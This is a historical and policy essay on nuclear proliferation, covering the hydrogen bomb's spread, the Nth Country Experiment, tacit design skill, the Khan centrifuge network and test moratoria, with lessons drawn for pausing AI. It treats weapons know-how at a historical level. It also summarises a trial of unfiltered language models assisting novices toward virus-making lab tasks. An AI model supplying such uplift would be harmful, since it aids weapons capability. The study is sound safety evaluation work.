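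China looks like the clearest case of independent research among the four followers. The Soviet Union withdrew its specialists in 1960, just before the Chinese hydrogen bomb studies began, and there is no good evidence that it had supplied a two-stage design. But China's physicists knew from earlier tests that a hydrogen bomb could work, and they could read whatever the three countries ahead of them had published.

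Michel Carayol, a physicist in the French weapons programme, proposed the right idea for a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1967, but it was one of several, and his colleagues did not follow it up. French participants later said that the British weapons scientist William Cook spoke to a French attaché in London that autumn and told him enough for them to recognise that Carayol was right. Britain had a reason to do President de Gaulle a favour, because he was blocking its attempt to join the European Economic Community. The story depends heavily on French recollections. If it is accurate, the French had found the answer themselves but needed help to identify it among their other ideas.

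### What American restraint might have changed

All five countries arrived at the two-stage design, and the Soviets and probably the Chinese did so without being given the answer. This could mean that any strong team would have found it, but only the Americans did so without knowing that anyone had succeeded. They took several years, and Bethe considered the discovery accidental, which Teller disputed. If Bethe was right, a second team that didn't know of an earlier success might have kept pursuing the wrong approach for much longer.

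The Soviet timetable supports the other reading, which gives more weight to the American example. In the summer of 1949 a conference of Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme, was busy with the fission test and did not act on the recommendation, either then or in the five months after the test. Then Truman announced his decision, and Beria immediately asked for draft orders, which Stalin signed before the end of February 1950. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

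Bundy saw no sign of Soviet hesitation, but he wrote before these papers were available. They show a delay but no decision to abstain. Soviet physicists were already working on two designs, and Sakharov's did not depend on American success. If Truman had kept quiet and done nothing, the Soviet Union would probably have built a hydrogen bomb later than it did. Nobody can say how much later, and the evidence gives little support to Oppenheimer and Conant's hope that the Soviets would copy American restraint.

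The United States might not have fallen far behind by waiting. Bundy reports that Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later compared both sides' tests and concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953 and still kept roughly level. The dates make this plausible. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. Had it started in August 1953 and worked at the same speed, it would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. This understates the Soviet lead, because Mike was an experimental device too heavy for an aircraft, while the Soviets dropped their 1955 bomb from one. But the United States had about 1,000 fission bombs in 1953, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Wellerstein also thinks it could have skipped the crash programme and still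 done well. Bundy accepts York's technical case, but says that any president who had chosen to stay out of the race would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to break through.

A mutual test ban would have reduced that risk without removing it. Its supporters were right that the Americans could detect large tests, since they had detected the Soviet one in 1949. But a ban would still have allowed laboratory work, so each side could have prepared a bomb to test later. The Americans might not have noticed such work, since according to Holloway they had no information about the Soviet thermonuclear programme before the August 1953 test.

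Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. But Stalin died four months after Mike, and his successors were more frightened of the weapon. Nikita Khrushchev said he could not sleep after his first nuclear briefing in September 1953, and in March 1954 Kurchatov and other scientists warned the leadership that a nuclear war could end all life on earth. By then both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons. If the Americans had postponed Mike, they could have made their offer to the new leaders in the spring of 1953, a few months before the Soviet test.

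## A bomb design from public sources, and the skills that paper leaves out

Three of the first five nuclear powers had inside help with their first bombs. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American weapons laboratories, set out to see how far a few physicists could get in designing a bomb from published sources alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, with N standing for the unknown number of countries that might yet build a bomb.

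### Three physicists and the open literature

Livermore began the project with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and worked on it half-time. Robert Selden, another new physicist on an Army posting, joined them full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb.

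The rules appear in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, which the American government later released with heavy cuts. The physicists had to design an explosive that would affect a small nation's foreign relations if it built even a few. They could read only unclassified material. When they wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they sent a written request through an intermediary, and a committee of senior laboratory staff replied with the result. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that has published papers on the project, explains that the laboratory required written communication so that nobody could give the answer away through a facial expression.

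The three had one large advantage over the wartime scientists. "We knew it could work", Dobson said in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). They also had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, some of which the American government had released to promote civilian nuclear power.

They could have designed a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. By December 1965 the team had a complete first design and expected to finish the final one in another month or two. Further calculations then gave them a much deeper understanding of the problem, and they did not submit their full report until December 1966.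 Frank puts the total effort at three person-years.

In April 1967 Livermore "tested" the bomb on paper. The two reviewers thought the designers were too confident about how powerful it would be, and the laboratory's computer programs gave different figures. But Dobson later recalled that Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

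The physicists believed their design was credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. From news reports, they also guessed that China might test a hydrogen bomb within about a year, and China did so six months later.

### What the experiment assumed away

The rules let the designers assume that any material was available in any shape. The experiment therefore left out purchasing and manufacture, which account for most of the cost. According to an estimate attached to the report, a reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people.

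Nobody built any part of the bomb for a real nuclear test. The committee's members also knew from long experience what a well-run experiment would show, so they supplied knowledge that a new nuclear state would lack. A real team would have to run the experiments itself and decide whether to believe the results.

In other ways the three had a harder time than a real team would. They spent long hours wording their requests, and they could not discuss their ideas with more experienced colleagues. Working inside a weapons laboratory might have given them an unfair advantage, so they kept a list of remarks that could have given them hints. The remarks the government has released look minor.

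When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nautilus therefore goes further than the experiment did when it concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon.

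### Skill that nobody wrote down

Frank also doubted that one country could pass the bomb to another on a few sheets of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Nearly thirty years later, the Edinburgh researchers MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that unwritten skill was crucial to designing nuclear weapons. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

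The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to go, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

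Much of the extra work, however, was finding out things nobody yet knew, such as how plutonium from a reactor behaves. Scientists could write down the answers once they had them, and by 1964 some were in libraries. The growth of Los Alamos therefore shows that the job was large, but not that it depended on unwritten skill. A better example of such skill is Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids. The Los Alamos physicists had treated implosion too mathematically, and they reportedly got most of their simple physical intuitions about it from talking to him.

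In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, the two researchers also point out that the Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the first American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet delay is weak evidence, since the date of the Soviet test depended on when enough plutonium was available. The British delay is stronger evidence, because several British scientists had worked on the original bomb and still ran into many practical problems. Some countries later received complete centrifuge drawings but never got a working plant out of them.

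Livermore also had trouble, even though it was in the same country as Los Alamos. According to Dennis, when the laboratory opened in 1952 its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, including secret papers, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, the designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar designs and materials, while the three young physicists of the 1960s chose a type of bomb that had already worked and never had to explode theirs.

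The most direct evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers there relied on simulation programs of up to a million lines, which they called codes. They said that even the best codes left out major pieces of physics, and that they were fairly pleased if a test result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. Designers had to judge which parts of a code to trust. They also had to decide whether defects such as a scratch on a component mattered, and in the late 1980s those at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon.

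One designer had tried and failed to put all this into a secret textbook. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had only about fifty good designers by one interviewee's count, or seventy by another's.

These people had reason to seem hard to replace, particularly when a nuclear test ban was under discussion. They also worked on compact, highly refined weapons, where small errors matter more than in a crude bomb. Still, the examples of the abandoned textbook and the scratched parts are too specific to dismiss easily as self-promotion.

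### Could a long halt uninvent the bomb?

If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their unwritten skill would eventually be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that after a halt of perhaps two generations, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. Drawings and textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted to build a bomb again would have to reinvent part of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that such a halt is likely.

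One objection is that computers and records could take the designers' place. Since the last American nuclear test in 1992, the country's weapons laboratories have relied on simulation, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and data from old tests. The two researchers reply that designers adjusted the computer codes to fit real tests and still needed judgement to use them. The American experience cannot settle the matter, because the laboratories have employed weapons scientists throughout, so weapons work continued after testing stopped.

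Another objection is that teams create tacit knowledge by working together, so a new team could create it again. The Nth Country experiment partly supports this view, since its physicists started with almost no relevant experience and developed a good deal of judgement within three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that recovering a lost skill is not necessarily easier than acquiring it the first time. But they concede that a new team would know from earlier programmes how hard the task was, and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. With those advantages, it would probably need less time than the first inventors did, even if much of the old skill had been lost.

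A crude bomb also takes less skill to make than a refined one. The two researchers write that nothing in their work rules out a crude device being built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, and that South Africa did this to some extent. Selden, who made his career in weapons after the experiment, thought that even a terrorist group could do it if it had a lot of resources and real technical ability. During a long halt, a country would therefore probably lose its ability to design advanced warheads well before it lost its ability to make a simple bomb.

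The effect of a pause in any technology depends heavily on its length. If it takes five or ten years to train an expert, a team that stays together and works on related problems will forget little in one year. It will also learn less than it would have without the pause, and in a fast-moving field like AI, this lost learning may matter more than forgetting.

A pause can erode the skill itself only if the experts disperse, nobody else continues the work, and the pause lasts long enough for people to forget or die. Team members who retire or change profession stop using their skill, but any who join a rival take it with them, and the pause may then help the rival more than a theft of documents would. If another country continues the work, the skill survives there.

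### Whether AI can replace hands-on skill

An AI system that could coach a beginner through practical work would weaken the barrier that tacit knowledge creates. The best test of this comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

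The researchers gave the participants a well-equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only ordinary internet sources. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

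Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it.

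The models seem to have helped most where a beginner could follow step-by-step instructions. They often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed genetic analysis. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because they could watch someone else do the work. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

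A repeat of the trial today might turn out differently. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes and people have had more practice using them, so wrong answers may hold participants back less than they did in 2025. Poor manual skills may still be a problem. The trial also provides little evidence about the trained scientists a state programme would hire, who would ask better questions and notice more of the errors.

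## The gas centrifuge and the Khan network: the same drawings, different results

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could assume they had as much fissile material as they needed. A real country has to make its own, and the gas centrifuge has become the usual way to do so in secret. The machine spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The nuclear power industry uses the same machines to make reactor fuel, so governments can hardly ban them.

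From the 1950s, one line of centrifuge designs passed from captured scientists in the Soviet Union to a European company, then to Pakistan, which passed them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's customers received similar drawings but had very different engineers, factories and motives. Their results therefore help show how useful a copied design is on its own.

### From Soviet captivity to a European company

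In 1941, American scientists budgeted nearly four times as much for centrifuges as for gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method they later relied on, according to Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*. They assigned all the work to Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia and gave up in 1944 when his machines did not work well enough. R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear proliferation whose research Wellerstein follows, thinks centrifuges could have worked at the time, because most of the engineering ideas Beams needed were already decades old. Beams's failure convinced the American government that the method was not worth pursuing.

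The Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian specialists to work on the same problem. In the early 1950s, a group that included Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe developed a much simpler centrifuge that ran reliably. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet weapons effort by five to ten years. That can't be true of the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium and came only four years after the American one. But German help may have saved a good deal of time later, in enriching uranium.

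The Soviets let Zippe go in 1956. He joined the West German firm Degussa and patented the design, and in 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Beams's university to reproduce his work. The commission then paid Union Carbide to develop the machine further and find out how easily it might spread. Burr, relying on Kemp's research, writes that a team of no more than 15 people succeeded within 15 months. According to the National Security Archive, Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small plant for a few bombs, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

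In 1954 the American government opposed Brazil's attempt to buy West German centrifuges, and in 1960 it agreed with its allies to keep the technology secret, according to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. By then Zippe had spent two years writing unclassified reports in Virginia. Carrigan reports that Iraqi scientists later used the specifications in one of them. The secrecy rules also came after the main advances, which Europeans had made outside the United States. Wellerstein thinks the rules mostly held back American researchers while Europeans carried on more freely.

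### What Khan took to Pakistan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands built their centrifuge plants through a joint company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for its Dutch side in the 1970s. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, he copied centrifuge drawings and returned to Pakistan, where he used them and his European business contacts to build an enrichment plant. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write that this plant produced the material for Pakistan's first bomb.

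Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and that they showed a model Urenco had already abandoned. They also did not explain why the designers had chosen certain materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's, and then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match.

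Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average. The comparison can't show whether copying slowed Pakistan down, because the countries that worked alone were building an easier machine and included industrial ones such as Italy and Sweden. Nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken to develop a simple centrifuge on its own. The drawings may have helped Pakistan less than Khan's European contacts, which let it buy parts that its own factories could not make.

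Pakistan may also have had help with the bomb itself. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan drawings of a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this help hardly sped up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb from the drawings. He may underrate the uranium, which would have let Pakistan build two bombs without waiting for its own plant to produce the material. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

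### Khan's customers

Pakistan transferred nuclear technology abroad from 1987 to 2002, according to Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*. Khan admitted in February 2004 that he had supplied at least three countries, according to *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a newspaper article reposted by Electricity Forum. At a Wilson Center event summarised by Litwak, Kroenig argued that the Pakistani government knew about the sales and supported them, because more nuclear states would complicate American strategy. His account differs from the common description of Khan as a rogue scientist.

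Iraq makes a useful comparison because it turned Khan down, fearing that his offer was a trap.

| Country | What arrived | Engineers and industry | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Incomplete Urenco drawings and Khan's contacts; reportedly a Chinese bomb design and some uranium | Scientists with foreign training, but factories that could not make many of the parts | Six years to complete a centrifuge design | Nuclear weapons |
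| Iraq | Zippe's published report, an old Urenco design and several German engineers | A state programme that struggled before the Germans came | Three and a half years to test a machine | War ended the programme in 1991 |
| Iran | Pakistani drawings and parts, from 1987 | Good universities and scientists with foreign training, but slow to make its own parts | 19 years to run a first complete group of machines | A large enrichment industry, but no bomb |
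| Libya | Centrifuge equipment and the promise of a complete weapons plant | Few people who could have used it | At least three years before the programme ended | Almost nothing |
| North Korea | The better of two Pakistani designs | Moved quickly to making parts at home | Probably making its own by 2009 | Nuclear weapons, but the first used plutonium |

Missing drawings don't easily explain why Iran took 19 years, since it received its first drawings and parts in 1987. It later said it had carried out only a few small enrichment tests, in 1999 and 2002. A non-government group, possibly an opposition one, revealed the programme in August 2002. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003, resumed it in January 2006 and ran a group of 164 linked machines that April. The suspension accounts for only about two of the 19 years.

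Carrigan describes one difficulty that did come from a lack of hands-on skill. Many of Iran's centrifuges destroyed themselves, and the engineers eventually traced the cause to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. They lost a number of machines and probably a few weeks finding it. It would have taken a great many such mistakes to delay Iran by a decade, so other problems must have mattered more. Montgomery blames a poor design, used and broken parts, weak management and Iran's slowness in learning to manufacture the machines itself. Iran recognised that the design was poor but did not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009. It still built a large industry, with about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014.

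North Korea made a better choice by starting from Pakistan's more advanced design, and it quickly learned to make the parts itself. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward. Montgomery thinks the help did allow North Korea to build a larger arsenal later.

### Why Libya failed

Libya bought more from Khan than any other customer. According to Dennis, Khan promised a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, including the equipment to shape the uranium or plutonium. Dennis could not see who in Libya would have used it. The country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Even if the whole plant had arrived, Libya would still have depended on its supplier for the skill to run it.

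Soviet civil nuclear aid from 1975 to 1986 had not given Libya that skill. The Rising Powers Initiative lists this aid among the cases that the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied. Khan said that Libya and Iran lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and know-how. He had reason to say so, because it made his sales look less dangerous, but Kemp reached a similar view of Libya. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that Libya's own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held it back.

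In Pakistan, the uranium and plutonium programmes competed harmfully and hardly anyone supervised Khan, so bad management alone can't explain why Libya's results were different. Pakistan kept going for more than two decades, and it had a neighbouring rival that had tested a bomb. Gaddafi may have wanted Libya's programme partly so he could bargain it away.

Libya also had less time. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment there. They had penetrated his network thoroughly enough to follow parts from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, and they had it stopped in 2003. Gaddafi then agreed to give up the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Three or four years after its first purchases, Pakistan did not have a finished centrifuge design either. So Libya's failure by 2003 does not prove that it would not have succeeded by 2020,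 although there was little sign that it had the engineers who might have made the programme work.

### Specialists who moved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills to countries like Libya. Carrigan writes that the programmes made slow progress, but the feared exodus to hostile states never happened. Many Soviet scientists did emigrate, mostly to the West.

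South Africa, which built and later dismantled a small arsenal, is her main example of the more usual route, training a country's own people abroad. In the 1960s it sent students to foreign nuclear laboratories, some of them through Atoms for Peace, an American programme of civil nuclear aid. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what they learned concerned peaceful uses, but it gave them the skills to run a programme. Khan likewise learned about centrifuges while working in Europe and then went home.

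Three examples weaken Carrigan's claim that successful programmes almost never recruit foreigners for important work. The Soviet Union used captive foreign specialists, and several disaffected German engineers rescued Iraq's centrifuge programme. Dennis adds that a former Soviet weapons scientist appears to have gone to Iran to teach work related to detonators. Of these three countries, though, only the Soviet Union finished a bomb, and its first did not depend on the centrifuge. Foreigners seem to help most when local engineers are already working on the problem and can learn from them.

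### Does foreign help spread the bomb?

In *Importing the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared many countries and found that those receiving what he calls sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He limits the term to help with designing or building a bomb, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with a plant that can produce it. Countries above a certain level of industrial development were also more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

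Fuhrmann also looked at ordinary civil cooperation, such as help with research reactors and power stations. His doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, linked such cooperation both to starting a weapons programme and to getting a bomb. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, he recalls that the United States supplied Iran long before it tried to stop the Iranian programme. His cases also include civil exports to Iraq and American cooperation with India.

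Hymans, in an article on Yugoslavia's programme, notes that few people blamed civil nuclear aid for the spread of weapons before India's test in 1974, and that the charge became more common after the discovery of Iraq's secret project in 1991. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* rejects the link between nuclear energy and weapons, even when it counts countries that only tried to get a bomb as proliferators. *Supply to Deny* argues that studies of the dangers of nuclear supply have obscured how much it has helped efforts to prevent proliferation.

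Montgomery uses the Khan network to argue that even sensitive help can slow a nuclear programme. Kroenig counts at least fourteen sensitive transfers between 1958 and 2002, and Montgomery thinks their success was limited. Khan's customers took on the centrifuge, a difficult machine, because they doubted their own industry and wanted a bomb quickly. Because they all bought similar parts, intelligence agencies that knew what to look for in one country could find it in the others. Knowledge of the machines also helped whoever used the Stuxnet computer worm to sabotage Iran's plant.

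In the mathematical model in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, technical aid speeds up the recipient's programme but also lets the donor see how capable the recipient is. The donor can then judge what to offer in return for restraint. Khan unintentionally gave Western governments some of the same information through his sales.

Jacques Hymans puts more weight on management. In his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he argues that leaders who interfere with their scientists' work weaken the professional commitment that a long project needs. Montgomery, drawing on Hymans and others, writes that personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. If so, some of the countries most eager to buy help are the least able to use it.

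Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher measured. Kroenig asked whether a country got the bomb, while Montgomery asked whether a particular transfer helped it get the bomb sooner. North Korea's case can support both of them. It received centrifuge technology from Pakistan and became a nuclear power, so a dataset would record help followed by a bomb, but its first bomb did not use that technology. Recipients may also have been more likely than other countries to succeed without help, because a government determined to have a bomb is more likely to look for foreign help.

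The cases are also few and vary a great deal. Kroenig's include French help to Israel, Soviet help to China and Chinese help to Pakistan. All three recipients already had able scientists or later trained them. Montgomery's strongest evidence comes from a single network with a poor product. Good help probably speeds up a capable programme, and Khan's package probably did much less for a weak one. Neither study can show how many years help usually saves.

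### Can export controls stop the centrifuge?

Export controls require companies to get permission before selling certain equipment or materials abroad. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that these controls can no longer stop countries from enriching uranium, because almost any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. A small secret plant would also be very hard to detect.

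Kemp studied about twenty centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp found thirteen of twenty states had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov (2014) reports a slightly different count, of fourteen countries that succeeded with few engineers and little equipment. According to Kemp, ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make a simple centrifuge during the 1970s and 1980s.

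Critics can point out that nobody wanted to stop most of the countries in his count. Italy and Sweden could build centrifuges, but neither built a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and so relied on buying abroad, often illegally. If that is right, controls on purchases put pressure on exactly the countries that depended on buying abroad.

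Kemp could answer that these countries chose to import because they wanted a better machine or thought buying would be quicker. A country that relies on imports may never have tried to do without them. Pakistan gave up its simpler design before anyone knew whether it would work. But Kemp's evidence also has a weakness, since a government with good engineers and open access to ordinary industrial goods may succeed where an isolated one would not.

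He does not want to abolish controls. He says they force countries to develop the technology themselves and spend time solving problems, and make high-performance centrifuges harder to build. They can also add to the difficulties of a government that already runs research badly, as in Libya and perhaps Iraq. Dennis also sees value in delay, because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

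The Khan cases show delay, but it is difficult to say how much of it was due to controls. Iran took 19 years to run its first complete group of machines, but it was working in secret with poor parts and an awkward design. Iraq had a working test machine in under four years despite controls, and a war then stopped its work. In Libya, tracking the shipments mattered more than forbidding them, because it gave Britain and the United States evidence they could use to persuade Gaddafi to stop.

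A future government could avoid some of this delay by learning from Iran and making a simple centrifuge at home. It would buy fewer suspicious parts, so export controls would slow it less and reveal less about its work. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb, including the threats they face and the prestige they hope to gain. Most countries that could build one have not, which he attributes mainly to their ties with other countries and the disapproval they would face.

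## Test moratoria, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran deal: what nuclear restraint contained

Besides controlling exports, governments have agreed to limit their own nuclear work. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing weapons from 1958 to 1961. Most other countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never to build nuclear weapons. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on how much uranium it could enrich.

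### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. According to the National Security Archive (2003), experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the other two countries did the same.

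All three hurried to test before the deadline. The Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official American history, lists nineteen full-scale tests and eighteen safety tests in Nevada in fifty days. The Soviet Union continued past the deadline, testing on 1 and 3 November. By then the Americans had carried out a record 77 tests in a year, and their laboratories had enough data for another year or two of work.

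The three governments had no treaty, and nobody built the 170 posts. Each country monitored the others with its own instruments while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this spying. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". By early 1963 President Kennedy was willing to accept five or six inspections a year and Khrushchev had offered two or three, but they never agreed on a number.

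France stayed outside the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960 (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Countries that already had tested weapons gave up much less by pausing than France would have, because France still had to find out whether its bomb worked.

In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists on 10 July, so they had seven weeks to prepare in secret. The United States had kept its Nevada site ready and began underground tests two weeks after the Soviet test, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

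During 1961 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons. In the six years up to 1958, they and Britain had exploded 231 in the atmosphere. The moratorium may therefore have only delayed some tests.

### Whether the pause slowed design work

Wellerstein thinks the lack of testing held back new warhead designs, although both stockpiles kept growing. Edward Teller told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the latest test series had improved American weapons by a factor of two to five, and that another year or two of testing could bring similar progress. Teller was lobbying against the moratorium, so he had good reason to exaggerate the progress that would be lost.

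Design work continued during the test moratorium. From early 1960, Los Alamos ran 35 small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. Eisenhower had ruled that these were not weapons tests. The laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments* explains that they helped identify safety problems in existing weapons. The designers could not make some of the necessary changes until full testing resumed.

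The largest bomb ever exploded also drew partly on work done during the pause. In May 1960 foreign newspapers speculated about gigantic bombs. One of Andrei Sakharov's colleagues later recalled that Sakharov and others checked whether such a weapon was plausible and came up with the scheme they eventually used. After Khrushchev approved the project in July 1961, they built the bomb in under four months and exploded it with a yield of 50 megatons. They worked this fast partly because they had tested an improved type of hydrogen bomb in February 1958 and still had the casing from an abandoned project.

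Shortly before the test, another colleague decided that the design would not work. Sakharov disagreed but could not prove it mathematically, so he made some changes to be safe. During the moratorium, designers could think of new weapons and calculate how they should behave, but they could not settle a dispute like this one without testing. The pause lasted nearly three years but probably delayed new warheads by less than that, because the laboratories had a backlog of data when it began and ideas ready to test when it ended.

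### The partial ban of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers wanted an agreement. They settled on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect explosions without sending inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had suggested the same kind of monitoring for hydrogen bombs in 1949. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in ten days, and their governments signed it on 5 August 1963.

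The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout decreased. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty did not impede American or Soviet weapons development, because testing moved underground. Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising them a large underground testing programme.

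Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would keep other countries from getting the bomb, above all China. His officials considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, and his negotiator, Averell Harriman, hinted at the subject in Moscow. Khrushchev did not respond. A senior CIA official had predicted in October 1962 that the Soviets would probably lack the influence to change China's plans. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

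### Kennedy's forecast and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At a news conference in March 1963, Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had tested them when he spoke. By the end of the 1970s, China and India had also done so, and Israel almost certainly had a bomb it did not acknowledge. Pakistan and North Korea have since built weapons, bringing today's total to nine. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

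Kennedy was describing a danger while arguing for a test ban, so the gap between fifteen and nine doesn't measure how many countries later agreements stopped.

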